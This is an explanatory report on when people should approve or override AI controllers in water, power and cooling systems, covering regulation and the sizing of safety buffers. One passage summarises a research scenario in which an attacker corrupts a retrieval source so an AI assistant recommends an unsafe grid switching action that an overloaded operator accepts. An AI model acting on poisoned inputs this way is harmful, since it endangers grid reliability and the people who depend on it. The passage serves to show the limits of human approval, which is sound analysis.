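# Human override rules for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, and what safety buffers cost

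## AI controllers, operating buffers and the two kinds of override

Water networks, power grids and large cooling plants run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes such as pumping or power supply. Much of it follows fixed rules written by engineers (for example, start the pump when the tank falls to a set level), and control-room staff handle whatever the rules do not cover. Some operators have given part of this work to an AI controller, software that uses machine learning to choose control actions or carry them out directly on equipment. It can lower costs by running equipment closer to its physical limits than cautious staff would. Human override rules determine when a person may stop the controller and when it must get a person's permission to go beyond its usual limits.

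At a hypothetical water utility on a winter evening, electricity is expensive until eleven and cheap afterwards. The AI controller forecasts ordinary demand and calculates that the cheapest plan is to leave the pumps off until eleven, which would let the town's storage tank drain well below its usual level. The operator on shift has to decide whether to allow this. On most nights, the tank would refill by morning and the utility would pay less for power. But the town would need the water if a main burst or a warehouse caught fire at half past ten, and a forecast based on ordinary evenings barely accounts for either. The plan would lower every electricity bill, but once in many years it might lead to a large loss.

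### From sensor to pump

An AI controller uses sensor measurements to operate physical equipment. K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, runs one of the better documented examples. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, sensors on pumps and pipes measure the quantity and quality of the water, and the readings go to the plant's supervisory control system. A model trained on three years of plant data then calculates control values, and the software switches equipment such as pumps on or off. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that the models run every one to five minutes to set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules, and that new sensor readings then show the result before the cycle repeats.

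At the intake, for example, the software reads the plant's inflow and outflow and the level of the clearwell (the tank that holds treated water), predicts how that level will change, and sets the inlet valves. For pumping, it forecasts demand, calculates the minimum pressure the reservoirs need, and picks the combination of pumps that delivers it with the least power. As with the decision about the tank, the saving comes from staying close to a minimum, so the margin already built into that minimum matters a great deal.

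An AI controller may send its control value straight to the equipment, or it may only recommend the value to a person, who enters it, changes it or ignores it. The same model may be used in both cases.

Swissgrid, which operates Switzerland's transmission grid, has used the same tool first to advise operators and then to act on its own. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes software that predicts the coming imbalance between generation and consumption and selects the cheapest energy to correct it. Operators were sceptical of the advisory version and hardly used it, partly because it took too much of their time, and Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise usage. Between January and May 2025, the company put an automatic version into service, which activates the balancing energy itself. Steiner is a communication manager at Swissgrid and gives no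 figures for savings or errors, so the account is weak evidence that the tool performs well. It is better evidence that a company might let software act because busy operators have little time to work through advice.

### Limits and buffers

A hard limit is the value beyond which equipment, service or people come to harm. The operating buffer is the distance operators keep between normal operation and that limit. Moving the hard limit inward by the size of the buffer gives the buffered limit, which the controller uses as its boundary. The unbuffered optimum is the best result an optimiser could plan if it stayed within the hard limit but kept no buffer.

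| | Power grid | Water tank | Cooling a server hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Demand equals all available generation; beyond this, the operator must cut customers off | The lowest level that still keeps enough pressure in the mains | The highest air temperature that the servers tolerate |
| Operating buffer | Generating capacity in reserve | Water stored above that level | Degrees of cooling below that temperature |
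| Buffered limit | The most demand the grid can serve without touching the reserve | The lowest level plus the stored reserve | The highest temperature minus those degrees |
| Unbuffered optimum | The cheapest schedule, free to use every power station and leave nothing in reserve | Pumping only in the cheapest hours, with the tank at its lowest level just before they begin | Running the chillers as little as possible, with the room at its highest temperature |

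Let *L* be the hard limit on the tank's level and *b* the buffer. The unbuffered optimum is the cheapest plan that keeps the level at or above *L* at every moment. With the buffer, the controller looks for the cheapest plan that keeps the level at or above *L* + *b*. Every plan that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the buffer can never lower the planned cost. But it can easily lower the actual cost, because the unbuffered optimum assumes that the forecast is right and the pumps start when told to.

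Buffer-biased operation means running a system so that it keeps its buffer even when using the buffer would be cheaper. (This is a descriptive phrase, as engineers have no single established term for the practice.) The operator can still use the buffer in some circumstances. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the Swiss grid operator first calls on manual frequency restoration reserve and saves the automatic kind for critical situations. Cost still affects what the software activates, but using the manual reserve first keeps the automatic reserve available.

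Automatic control can also enlarge a buffer. The research organisation RAND modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, with AI adjusting the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings. In the model, the software more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. Override rules have to deal with cases like the tank, where the saving comes from reducing the buffer.

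A controller may break a buffered limit even when it has been told about it. Operators can therefore add a safety filter, a separate program that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks any that would break a buffered limit. The filter is separate so that a fault in the controller does not disable it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act's oversight measures for high-risk systems similarly include, where relevant, built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override itself. Only a person can lift such a limit, so it is necessary to decide who may do so and on what terms.

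### Takeover and limit override

An override can be either a takeover or a limit override. In a takeover, a person stops the AI controller or replaces its action. For example, the operator at the water utility might notice that the tank is falling faster than forecast and start the pumps by hand. In a limit override, a person permits operation past a buffered limit for a stated time. The operator might agree to the controller's plan and let the tank drop into its reserve until eleven.

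A takeover usually makes operation more cautious. It returns the plant to its fallback state, a tested mode that does not involve the AI controller, such as the old rule that starts the pumps at a fixed level. If the operator was mistaken and the controller was fine, the utility has bought some expensive electricity and has a fuller tank than it needed. A limit override makes operation less cautious, and if it is mistaken, the town may have no water pressure during a fire. A limit override therefore calls for a risk acceptance first, meaning a recorded decision by a named, authorised person to bear a stated risk.

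The two acts also differ in urgency. A controller that issues new settings every few minutes, as K-water's does, can repeat a bad one several times while the operator looks for a supervisor. A request to save money by using the reserve can nearly always wait, since the utility knows its electricity tariff well in advance. (A fire that drains the tank is another matter. The utility stored the water for exactly that purpose, and nobody should need a signature to fight a fire with it.)

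If the utility wrote a single rule for both, it would be far too strict for the takeover or far too loose for the limit override. Requiring a manager's recorded acceptance suits the limit override, but an operator who suspected a stuck level sensor would have to find a manager before touching the pumps, and some would leave the controller running instead. Letting anyone on shift override at once and without giving reasons suits the takeover, but any operator could then draw down the town's reserve to reduce the evening's power bill. The lower level would start to look normal after a month of cheap and uneventful nights.

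The qualification "usually" matters because stopping a controller that is refilling a low tank also stops the refilling, and a fallback state that nobody has tested recently may be more dangerous than the software it replaces. An operator who takes control and then drains the tank below the buffered limit by hand has performed both kinds of override, and needs permission for the second. Whether an action needs permission should depend on the direction in which it moves the system relative to the buffered limit, regardless of whether a person or a program is running the pumps.

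Two further terms describe the person's role in ordinary operation. With a human in the loop, an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the controller acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead only in the second arrangement. Sharma and Pursiainen treat this as the crucial distinction among the forms of oversight they compare. They recommend a human on the loop for steady running and a human in the loop for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service or reconfiguring a network. They also accept full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing electrical load within milliseconds.

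They add that one system may need several of these arrangements at once. The tank is an example. Above the buffered limit, the controller can run the pumps on its own while the operator stays on the loop, able to take over. The controller must stop and request approval before going below the limit, which puts a person in the loop for that decision. The person's role therefore changes at the buffered limit, below which the water is no longer spare.

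### Where AI already acts, and where it only advises

AI directly controls some critical infrastructure, but few cases are well documented. Swissgrid's tool activates balancing energy fully automatically, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Shin describes a larger case at K-water, where AI controls all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone treatment, as part of a programme covering 43 plants. In chemical dosing, operators used to need more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the raw water because they relied on laboratory tests and reference tables. The software sorts incoming water into ten types, predicts the right dose and sets it in real time.

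K-water's description of these plants as autonomous is somewhat overstated. Asia Today's May 2026 report *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다* places them at the first of the company's three levels of autonomy. It gives 2030 as the target for both the second level and full autonomy, so the actual schedule is unclear. Another Asia Today report from the same month, *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*, describes the AI functions as assistance to human staff. Most likely, the software adjusts doses and flows by itself, with people still on the loop at every plant.

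The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam* puts the savings from AI at about 11 billion won a year across the 43 plants, based on the company's own figures. In Shin's breakdown, nearly half comes from cheaper inspection and only about a fifth from electricity, so a utility can evidently gain a good deal from AI without letting a tank run low.

Elsewhere, especially in power grid control rooms, AI mostly advises. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, has built an application that answers operators' questions about alarms in plain English, and its latest additions include "basic suggested actions" (EPRI, 2026). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes real-time insights and recommendations for its staff in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho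 National Laboratory, presents AI to grid operators as an analytical assistant that supports human judgment. Joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC (2025), also tells owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop.

Finnish industry appears to be just as careful. The trade publication ETN quotes Timo Lindfors, an executive at the IT company Advania, who knows of no Finnish site where AI changes an industrial network without human approval. Lindfors says that in many critical settings, a second expert must check even a human expert's changes. He expects companies to give AI narrow tasks at first and loosen the limits as it proves reliable. Advania sells network services, and Lindfors may not know of every site.

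Nobody has a complete count of the AI systems that directly control critical infrastructure. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as the growing uses, none of which involves running a pump or a power station. Connecticut's Attorney General, William Tong, asked for a similar review in October. His office knows that utilities there have used AI, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), but the extent of that use is not public. The known cases of direct control are therefore a minimum, and they come largely from companies that chose to publicize their systems.

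## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

If each of the eight treatment processes at a K-water plant received a new setting every one to five minutes, staff who had to approve every setting would make 2,304 to 11,520 decisions a day, and would soon approve settings without reading them. A utility therefore has to choose the few actions that a person should decide and leave the rest to the controller or other automatic equipment.

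### A procedure for sorting actions

Sharma and Pursiainen list several factors that should guide the choice, including the consequences of an error, the response time and the operator's mental load, but they do not explain how to weigh one against another. A workable procedure is to consider consequence first, then reversibility, then the time available:

1. Describe the action, including its size and the conditions in which the controller may take it. "Changing the pump schedule" is too broad, because a schedule that keeps the tank's reserve is much safer than one that uses it.
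2. Write down the worst credible result if the action is wrong. If that result is minor, the controller may act alone.
3. Estimate how long staff would take to notice the mistake and undo it, and how soon the harm would arrive. If they could comfortably undo it in time, the controller may act with a person on the loop.
4. For every remaining action, estimate how long it can wait before the delay itself does harm, and how long a person would take to answer. If it can wait, a person must approve it first. If it can't, automatic protection has to carry it out, using settings that people approved in advance.

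Requiring approval is practical only if a person has time to decide before the action is needed. Whether a mistaken action can be reversed depends on how much time is available afterwards. An operator can reclose an open circuit breaker in seconds, for example, but this only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the neighbouring lines overload.

The estimate of how long a person takes to answer should come from a night when one operator is on shift and several alarms are sounding. Times from quiet day shifts will be too short.

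It also helps to ask what would happen if nobody answered a request for approval. If the operator at the water utility never replies to a request to use the reserve, the utility pays a little more to run the pumps at the evening price. But a short-circuited transformer may burn if nobody replies to a request to disconnect it.

### Applying the procedure to four actions

| Action | Worst credible result if wrong | Can staff undo it before harm? | Can it wait for an answer? | Arrangement |
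|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a cooling setpoint, within the buffered limit | Servers run somewhat warmer | Usually | Yes | Controller acts, with a person on the loop |
| Pump schedule that uses the tank's reserve | Too little water for a fire or a burst main | No, because refilling takes hours | Yes, at the cost of dearer electricity | A person approves first |
| Planned switching of a transmission line | Other lines overload and customers lose power | Not reliably | Yes | A person approves first |
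| Emergency disconnection of failing equipment | A needless local outage, or a wide blackout if the protection fails to act | Only in part | No | Automatic, with settings approved in advance |

A controller could do harm even with the cooling setpoint (the temperature the cooling system tries to hold), which looks like the easiest case. If it raised the setpoint half a degree ten times in a night, each step would be minor but the total would be five degrees. The description in step 1 should therefore cap both the size of each step and the total change over a period. The answer also changes when a chiller is out of service, because the room would heat up faster and staff would have less time to correct a mistake.

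The controller should request approval for the pump schedule when it proposes the plan, before the pumps stop. Early in the evening, the operator can reject the plan and start the pumps while the tank is still fairly full. By half past ten the water has gone, and starting the pumps will not replace it before the fire engines need it. If the controller requested approval only when the level reached the buffered limit, the tank would already be as low as the utility normally allows. Until the operator decides, the controller should keep to a schedule that preserves the reserve.

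Opening a transmission line shifts its power onto neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Engineers usually plan such switching well ahead, so there is time for approval. But approval can offer very little protection. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a constructed scenario in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant for advice during incidents. An attacker corrupts a source from which the assistant retrieves information, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, short of time and worn down by alarms, accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. The scenario is not evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates why a person's approval should count as a safeguard only if that person has the time and information to refuse.

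Some emergency disconnections are much more urgent than others, so the utility should separate them by speed before deciding which need a person's approval. If a grid operator expects a power shortage that evening, managers have hours to decide which districts to cut off and when. If a generator fails and the grid's frequency is collapsing, automatic equipment may have to disconnect some customers within seconds to keep the power on for the rest.

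### When there is no time to ask

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in a blackout that took about 90 seconds to unfold. People and conventional software ran the grid, and ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, does not list AI among the causes in its summary of the expert panel's final report. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections, which led to fast voltage rises and a cascade of further disconnections. An operator who needed two minutes to read the alarms and approve a response would have acted about 30 seconds too late.

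In an event that fast, protection equipment has to act by itself, so people have to make their decisions beforehand. They can choose the voltage at which a generator disconnects, how long the equipment waits before acting, and which customers lose supply first. Approving these settings deserves more care than approving a single action during an event, because a setting may operate many times, at many sites, with nobody checking.

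Fast protection can also make things worse. A generator that disconnects to protect itself from high voltage may push the voltage up further for those still connected. A setting that looks prudent to the owner of one power station may therefore endanger the grid, so these settings should also need approval from someone responsible for the whole system.

Large data centres are creating a similar problem in North America, again without an AI controller running the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, has observed large customers cutting their demand, or making it oscillate, within seconds. This leaves operators little or no room to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a law firm's summary of NERC's voluntary May 2026 guideline.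 Texas RE, the regional reliability body, gives the same warning in its *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*.

Thapa and colleagues extend the worry about speed to AI. Operators have traditionally secured infrastructure on the assumption that decisions happen slowly enough for someone to step in. AI shortens the interval between decisions, so other automated tools may reuse a wrong output before anyone has examined it, leaving the person nominally in charge unable to change the outcome.

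The argument is right about fast physical events, but that difficulty is older than AI. Protective relays were disconnecting faulty lines faster than any person could long before machine learning. AI speeds up decisions that people used to make slowly, and that speed is often optional. For example, a tank doesn't drain faster because software can replan the pumps every minute, so the utility could have the controller issue one plan an hour and give the operator time to read it, probably at little cost.

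Sometimes an action is too serious to automate and too urgent for approval. The utility may then be able to gain time by keeping a larger operating buffer. More water in the tank gives the operator longer to investigate a sudden fall in the level, and more generating reserve gives a control room longer to replace a failed power station. (No affordable reserve would turn a 90-second voltage collapse into something a committee could discuss.)

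### Testing the oversight modes against speed

Besides full automation, a human on the loop and a human in the loop, Sharma and Pursiainen describe a fourth mode, the human in command. Here people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works only within them. The four modes hold up differently when events move fast:

| Mode | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | What happens when events outpace people |
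|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Routine operation and instant physical stabilisation | It keeps up, but repeats any error in its design |
| Human on the loop | Predictive maintenance and steady running | The person watches the harm happen |
| Human in the loop | Restoring service, reconfiguring networks | The action comes too late, or the person approves it unread |
| Human in command | Crisis management and disaster recovery | It works if people set the limits beforehand |

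Human-on-the-loop oversight is the weakest of these under time pressure, because a system that has been running steadily can become unstable within seconds. The decision to rely on it should depend on how quickly a fault would cause harm rather than on how steadily the system has been running. It is adequate for a slowly draining tank, where an operator who notices an odd reading has time to start the pumps, but not for voltage control on a stressed grid, even after a calm month.

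Sharma and Pursiainen reserve the human in command mostly for crises, such as large infrastructure failures, when political and ethical trade-offs arise. Human command seems at least as useful on an ordinary day, because the most important settings are already in place when a crisis begins. An engineer who approves the settings of a protective relay is setting limits within which a machine will later act alone. People can control a decision that lasts a fraction of a second only by setting such limits in advance.

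Sharma and Pursiainen base their modes on earlier literature and international standards rather than on trials. Their examples mostly involve robots. For water systems, they recommend a human on the loop while robots inspect pipes and dams, and a human in the loop where a decision to intervene affects safety or continuity of service. Applying this advice to software that runs the pumps is reasonable, but it relies on an analogy with robots.

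### What the joint guidance recommends

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partner agencies from five other countries, published guidance that distinguishes passive AI systems from active ones, which directly influence control. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. The agencies urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

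The agencies want points at which a person must intervene when AI actively updates control logic, the rules for how equipment responds to its readings. One such rule is the tank level at which a pump starts. Switching the pump on once affects a single evening, but changing the starting level affects every later evening and may also alter the old rule that the utility was relying on as its fallback state. Such a change is easy to miss and can nearly always wait, so under the sorting procedure a person should approve it. A person should also approve the settings of fast protection relays, even though nobody can approve each operation of the relay.

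The guidance suggests three triggers for an intervention point: a safety threshold, the output of an alternative sensor, or a change of state. At the water utility, the controller might have to stop and wait for a person's approval when the level nears the buffered limit, when a second gauge disagrees with the first, or when a pump drops out of service.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety standards, but they give no figures. A water utility might return to its old level-based rule when the error in the demand forecast exceeds a set limit, which it would have to work out from its own records. If the threshold guards against a fast failure, the return should be automatic.

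The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reason is that these models can invent plausible but false data. Models have improved considerably since December 2025, but the agencies also warn that investigators and auditors may struggle to establish why a model made a particular decision. The advice does not rule out language models in business systems, and the agencies see conventional predictive models as the typical choice closer to the equipment.

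A language model that only recommends actions is harder to classify. A chatbot that explains an alarm formally makes no safety decision, but in practice it makes one if a hurried operator does whatever it suggests. A utility should ask how often its operators reject the tool's advice, and whether they would have time to do so.

The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligations. It can still help an engineer justify an approval rule to a reluctant manager.

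### Who has authority over the North American grid

NERC's reliability standards, by contrast, are mandatory. *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions to others. Power station operators and local distribution companies must comply with these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If they cannot comply, they must tell the transmission operator.

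NERC wrote the requirements for control rooms run by people and conventional software, and none of them mentions AI. They still affect what an AI controller may do. Cost is not among the exceptions, so a power station could not refuse an instruction because its optimiser had found a cheaper schedule. Its staff need a way to make the controller follow the instruction, or to run the station without it.

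Another requirement is that the transmission operator use the most restrictive value when calculations of a system operating limit disagree. If AI software calculated that a line could safely carry more power than the engineers' own study allowed, the engineers' figure would presumably stand. The standard also limits how long an operator may exceed the limits that protect the wider grid, and requires an assessment of current conditions at least every 30 minutes. People can approve corrective switching within these intervals in many cases, but a collapse like the Iberian one happens much faster.

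NERC also requires companies to give their control-room staff authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control and monitoring equipment. An AI monitoring tool would probably fall under this rule, in which case its supplier would need the operators' approval to take it offline for an update. A company might easily miss this action when deciding which ones need approval, because the supplier takes it rather than the controller.

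### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, they must also have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

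Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. This is closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop. A company could comply and still let its controller drain the tank without approval, as long as the operator could stop it. The company still decides which actions need approval.

The obligations for critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. It left Article 14 unchanged. Systems already in service by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could affect city-run water utilities.

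Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. For critical infrastructure, it covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples. It includes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but excludes software that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid.

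One of the European Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. The Commission excludes a human-supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances, perhaps every 15 minutes, because it finds no direct link between the system and the potential harm. Yet it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. Swissgrid's tool would be a harder case if Switzerland were in the EU, because it acts on its own forecast.

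The tank controller is a borderline case too. Under the amended Act, AI used solely to optimise performance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. But the European Union also provides that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one. A controller meant to cut the electricity bill seems to fall under the first rule, but it could endanger people if it emptied the tank on the night of a fire.

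Whether the controller counts as high-risk may depend largely on what else protects the tank. The European Commission excludes a tool for planning gas pipeline maintenance from the high-risk category partly because the existing safety systems remain independent of it. By the same reasoning, a utility might take its controller out of that category by adding a separate safety filter. Article 14 would then no longer apply to the controller, and only the utility's own rules or some other law would ensure that a person could stop it.

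## Setting the size of the buffer

The tank controller must request approval before it lowers the level below the buffered limit, so a badly sized buffer also makes the approval rule less effective. If the buffer is too large, requests arrive every evening and staff get used to granting them. If it is too small, the controller can run the tank dangerously low without approval.

Engineers mainly size buffers in three ways: to let the system survive the loss of any one component, to cover forecast error with a chosen probability, or to withstand every case in a defined set. Each method guards against different events, and operators often combine them.

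In the example, the tank holds 10,000 m³ and the hard limit is 2,000 m³. This leaves 8,000 m³ to divide between the buffer and the water the controller may use to avoid the evening electricity price.

### Surviving the loss of any one component

Under the N-1 rule, a system with *N* components must stay within its limits after losing any one of them. The buffer must therefore be at least as large as the worst single loss:

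*b* = max(*ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂, …, *ℓ*ₙ)

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is what the system loses between the failure of component *i* and its replacement. For a pump, this is its flow multiplied by the time staff need to start another. If the largest pump delivered 300 m³ an hour and staff needed four hours to start another, the tank would need a buffer of 1,200 m³.

Power grids have long used this rule, under human operators and conventional software. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* requires the bodies that balance supply and demand to prepare a reserve at least equal to their most severe single contingency, usually the loss of the largest power station or import line. The rule needs no estimate of probability, and an auditor can check it against a list of equipment. But because it ignores how likely a failure is, it sets the same buffer for a utility with new pumps as for one whose pumps break down every month.

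The N-1 rule does not cover two failures at once. NERC excuses operators from its recovery requirement when several losses together exceed the worst single one. NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015) acknowledges that these large events occur, but argues that a fixed recovery deadline is too simple for them and that other standards cover them. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved BAL-002-2 in 2017 but told NERC to study the risk from such losses. It also wanted data on further losses that occur while operators are still rebuilding their reserve.

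A reserve also has to be available in time. *Dynamic Operational Reserve Margin Assessment from Risk-Constrained Unit Commitment States* (2026) found that the conventional margin in a small test network stayed positive throughout, because installed capacity far exceeded demand. But at times the generators could not have delivered enough of that capacity within five minutes.

### Covering forecast error to a chosen probability

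A tank can run low without anything breaking, simply because the town uses more water than expected. Let *ε* be actual use minus forecast use over the hours needed to restore pumping. The plan already allows for the forecast use, so the buffer only has to cover the error. The utility chooses an acceptable chance *α* of breaching the hard limit and finds the smallest buffer for which

P(*ε* > *b*) ≤ *α*

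If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation *σ*, the answer is *b* = *zσ*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability *α*. With *σ* = 600 m³, the results are:

| Chance of breaching the limit | *z* | Buffer | Buffered limit | Water left for saving money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 987 m³ | 2,987 m³ | 7,013 m³ |
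| 1% | 2.326 | 1,396 m³ | 3,396 m³ | 6,604 m³ |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 1,854 m³ | 3,854 m³ | 6,146 m³ |

These are the chances of a breach each time the tank is at its buffered limit and pumping takes that long to return. If this happened every night, a 5 percent chance would mean about 18 breaches a year, 1 percent between three and four, and 0.1 percent one every 2.7 years. To judge whether 1 percent is cautious, the utility therefore needs to know how often the controller will take the tank that low.

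The European Union combines this method with the N-1 rule. Its grid operators must hold enough reserve to cover the largest single loss, and to cover the imbalances in their historical records at least 99 percent of the time, which leaves up to about 88 hours a year uncovered. Nordic operators chose 99.5 percent for regional sizing, according to *Explanatory document RCC sizing* (2026), published by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. They found that 99 percent or less consistently threatened security limits, while 100 percent let outliers inflate the requirement. A water utility should be careful about excluding outliers, because an outlier may be a faulty reading or real demand on the night of a fire.

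Limiting the chance of a breach also doesn't limit how severe the breach can be. *Optimal Pump Control for Water Distribution Networks via Data-based Distributional Robustness* (2020) makes this point about pump scheduling, and adds that the calculation can understate the risk because nobody ever knows the true distribution of the errors.

### Withstanding every case in a defined set

Robust optimisation does without probabilities. Engineers define a set *U* of cases that the system must survive, and the buffer has to cover the worst of them:

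*b* = max *d*(*u*), over every case *u* in *U*

where *d*(*u*) is the water that case *u* would take from the buffer. Suppose that demand could exceed the forecast by up to 400 m³ in any hour, but in no more than four of the hours before pumping returns. The worst case is four bad hours, so the buffer is 1,600 m³. Without the cap of four, a six-hour repair would require 2,400 m³.

The buffer's size depends almost entirely on which cases the engineers include in the set it must cover. The utility pays in full to cover the worst of those cases, however unlikely, but the buffer guarantees no protection against a case just outside the set.

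Data can help determine which outcomes the buffer should cover. For power outages, *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) uses past records to calculate a range for each region and another for the total. The range for the total excludes the case in which every region has its worst outage at once. Such a set contains the real outcome only with a stated probability, so the problem of the remaining few percent remains. In *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026), for example, a 95 percent set covers at least 95 percent of future hours if the future resembles the calibration data. Even then, the set does not account for equipment failures, limits on how fast generators can respond, or errors in the grid model.

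### How the calculation goes wrong

In the table of tank buffers, cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes only another 458 m³. That figure assumes that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Real forecast errors often have fatter tails, so the next table uses a fat-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) with the same standard deviation of 600 m³.

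| Intended chance of a breach | Buffer from the normal formula | Actual chance with fat tails | Buffer needed with fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 987 m³ | 3.3% | 815 m³ |
| 1% | 1,396 m³ | 1.4% | 1,573 m³ |
| 0.1% | 1,854 m³ | 0.6% | 3,538 m³ |

For an intended risk of 5 percent, the normal formula is too cautious. For 0.1 percent, the true risk is about six times the intended one, and the buffer would have to be nearly twice as large to meet the target. A utility that tested the formula only on common errors would therefore not see that it underestimates the risk of rare, large ones. Breaches are also deeper with fat tails, averaging about 770 m³ with the 1,396 m³ buffer, compared with about 200 m³ if the errors are normal.

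Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues at EPRI (2026) found a similar pattern in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, using synthetic data modelled on New York's grid. When the target was to cover 90 percent of errors, the normal method tended to cover more. Yet in most areas it underestimated the risk from errors larger than the reserve, often by a wide margin, because it gave too little weight to extreme errors.

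A buffer can also be too small because errors share a cause. Suppose the utility calculated its 600 m³ by combining two districts, each with a standard deviation of 424 m³, assuming their errors were unrelated. If a cold snap bursts pipes in both, the errors rise together and the combined standard deviation is 849 m³. The buffer then leaves a risk of 1.4 percent instead of the intended 0.1 percent.

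Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues likewise treat errors in demand, wind and solar forecasts as independent. They checked this assumption and found no correlation above 0.09 in absolute value. But a correlation calculated over a whole year can be close to zero even if the errors move together in the few storms that matter most.

The N-1 rule can also fail when one cause disables several components. If all the pumps use one power supply, a utility that lists only pumps as components will prepare to lose one pump and may lose them all. A utility that needs 1,200 m³ for a pump failure and 1,396 m³ for forecast error, and keeps only the larger buffer, assumes that the failure and the error will not coincide. A hard frost could cause both, and covering them together would take 2,596 m³.

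The AI controller can make the old error records misleading. It leaves the pumps off longest on evenings when the demand forecast is lowest, and some of those forecasts are low by mistake. Even if errors average zero over the year, they will tend to be positive on the evenings the controller picks. If the errors averaged 300 m³ on those evenings, the 1 percent buffer would carry a risk of 3.4 percent. The new schedule may also wear out the pumps by starting and stopping them more often. If repairs took twice as long, and errors in different hours were independent, the same buffer would carry a risk of 5 percent.

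European grid operators must allow for any significant change they expect in the distribution of imbalances. Handing a tank to an AI controller is a change of this kind, so the utility should start with a larger buffer than its old records suggest.

### Fixed buffers and varying buffers

A fixed buffer is the same size in calm and stormy weather. For example, ENTSO-E's suggested formula for one type of reserve, given in *A Machine Learning Model for Procurement of Secondary Reserve Capacity* (Passagem dos Santos and Algarvio, 2025), uses only the highest expected demand: √(10 × demand + 150²) − 150, in megawatts. For a demand of 30,000 MW, it gives 418 MW.

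Dynamic sizing instead adjusts the buffer to the forecast's uncertainty. Suppose the standard deviation of the tank's forecast errors is 450 m³ on four nights out of five and 1,000 m³ on the fifth, which comes to about 600 m³ overall. The fixed buffer of 1,396 m³ then gives a 0.1 percent risk on calm nights and an 8 percent risk on stormy ones. A buffer of 1,047 m³ on calm nights and 2,326 m³ on stormy ones keeps the risk at 1 percent every night and averages 1,303 m³. This lowers the town's overall risk and, on average, leaves the controller more water to work with.

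This only works if the utility can tell which nights will be stormy. If it mistakes a stormy night for a calm one, the 1,047 m³ buffer gives a 15 percent risk, nearly twice that of the fixed buffer.

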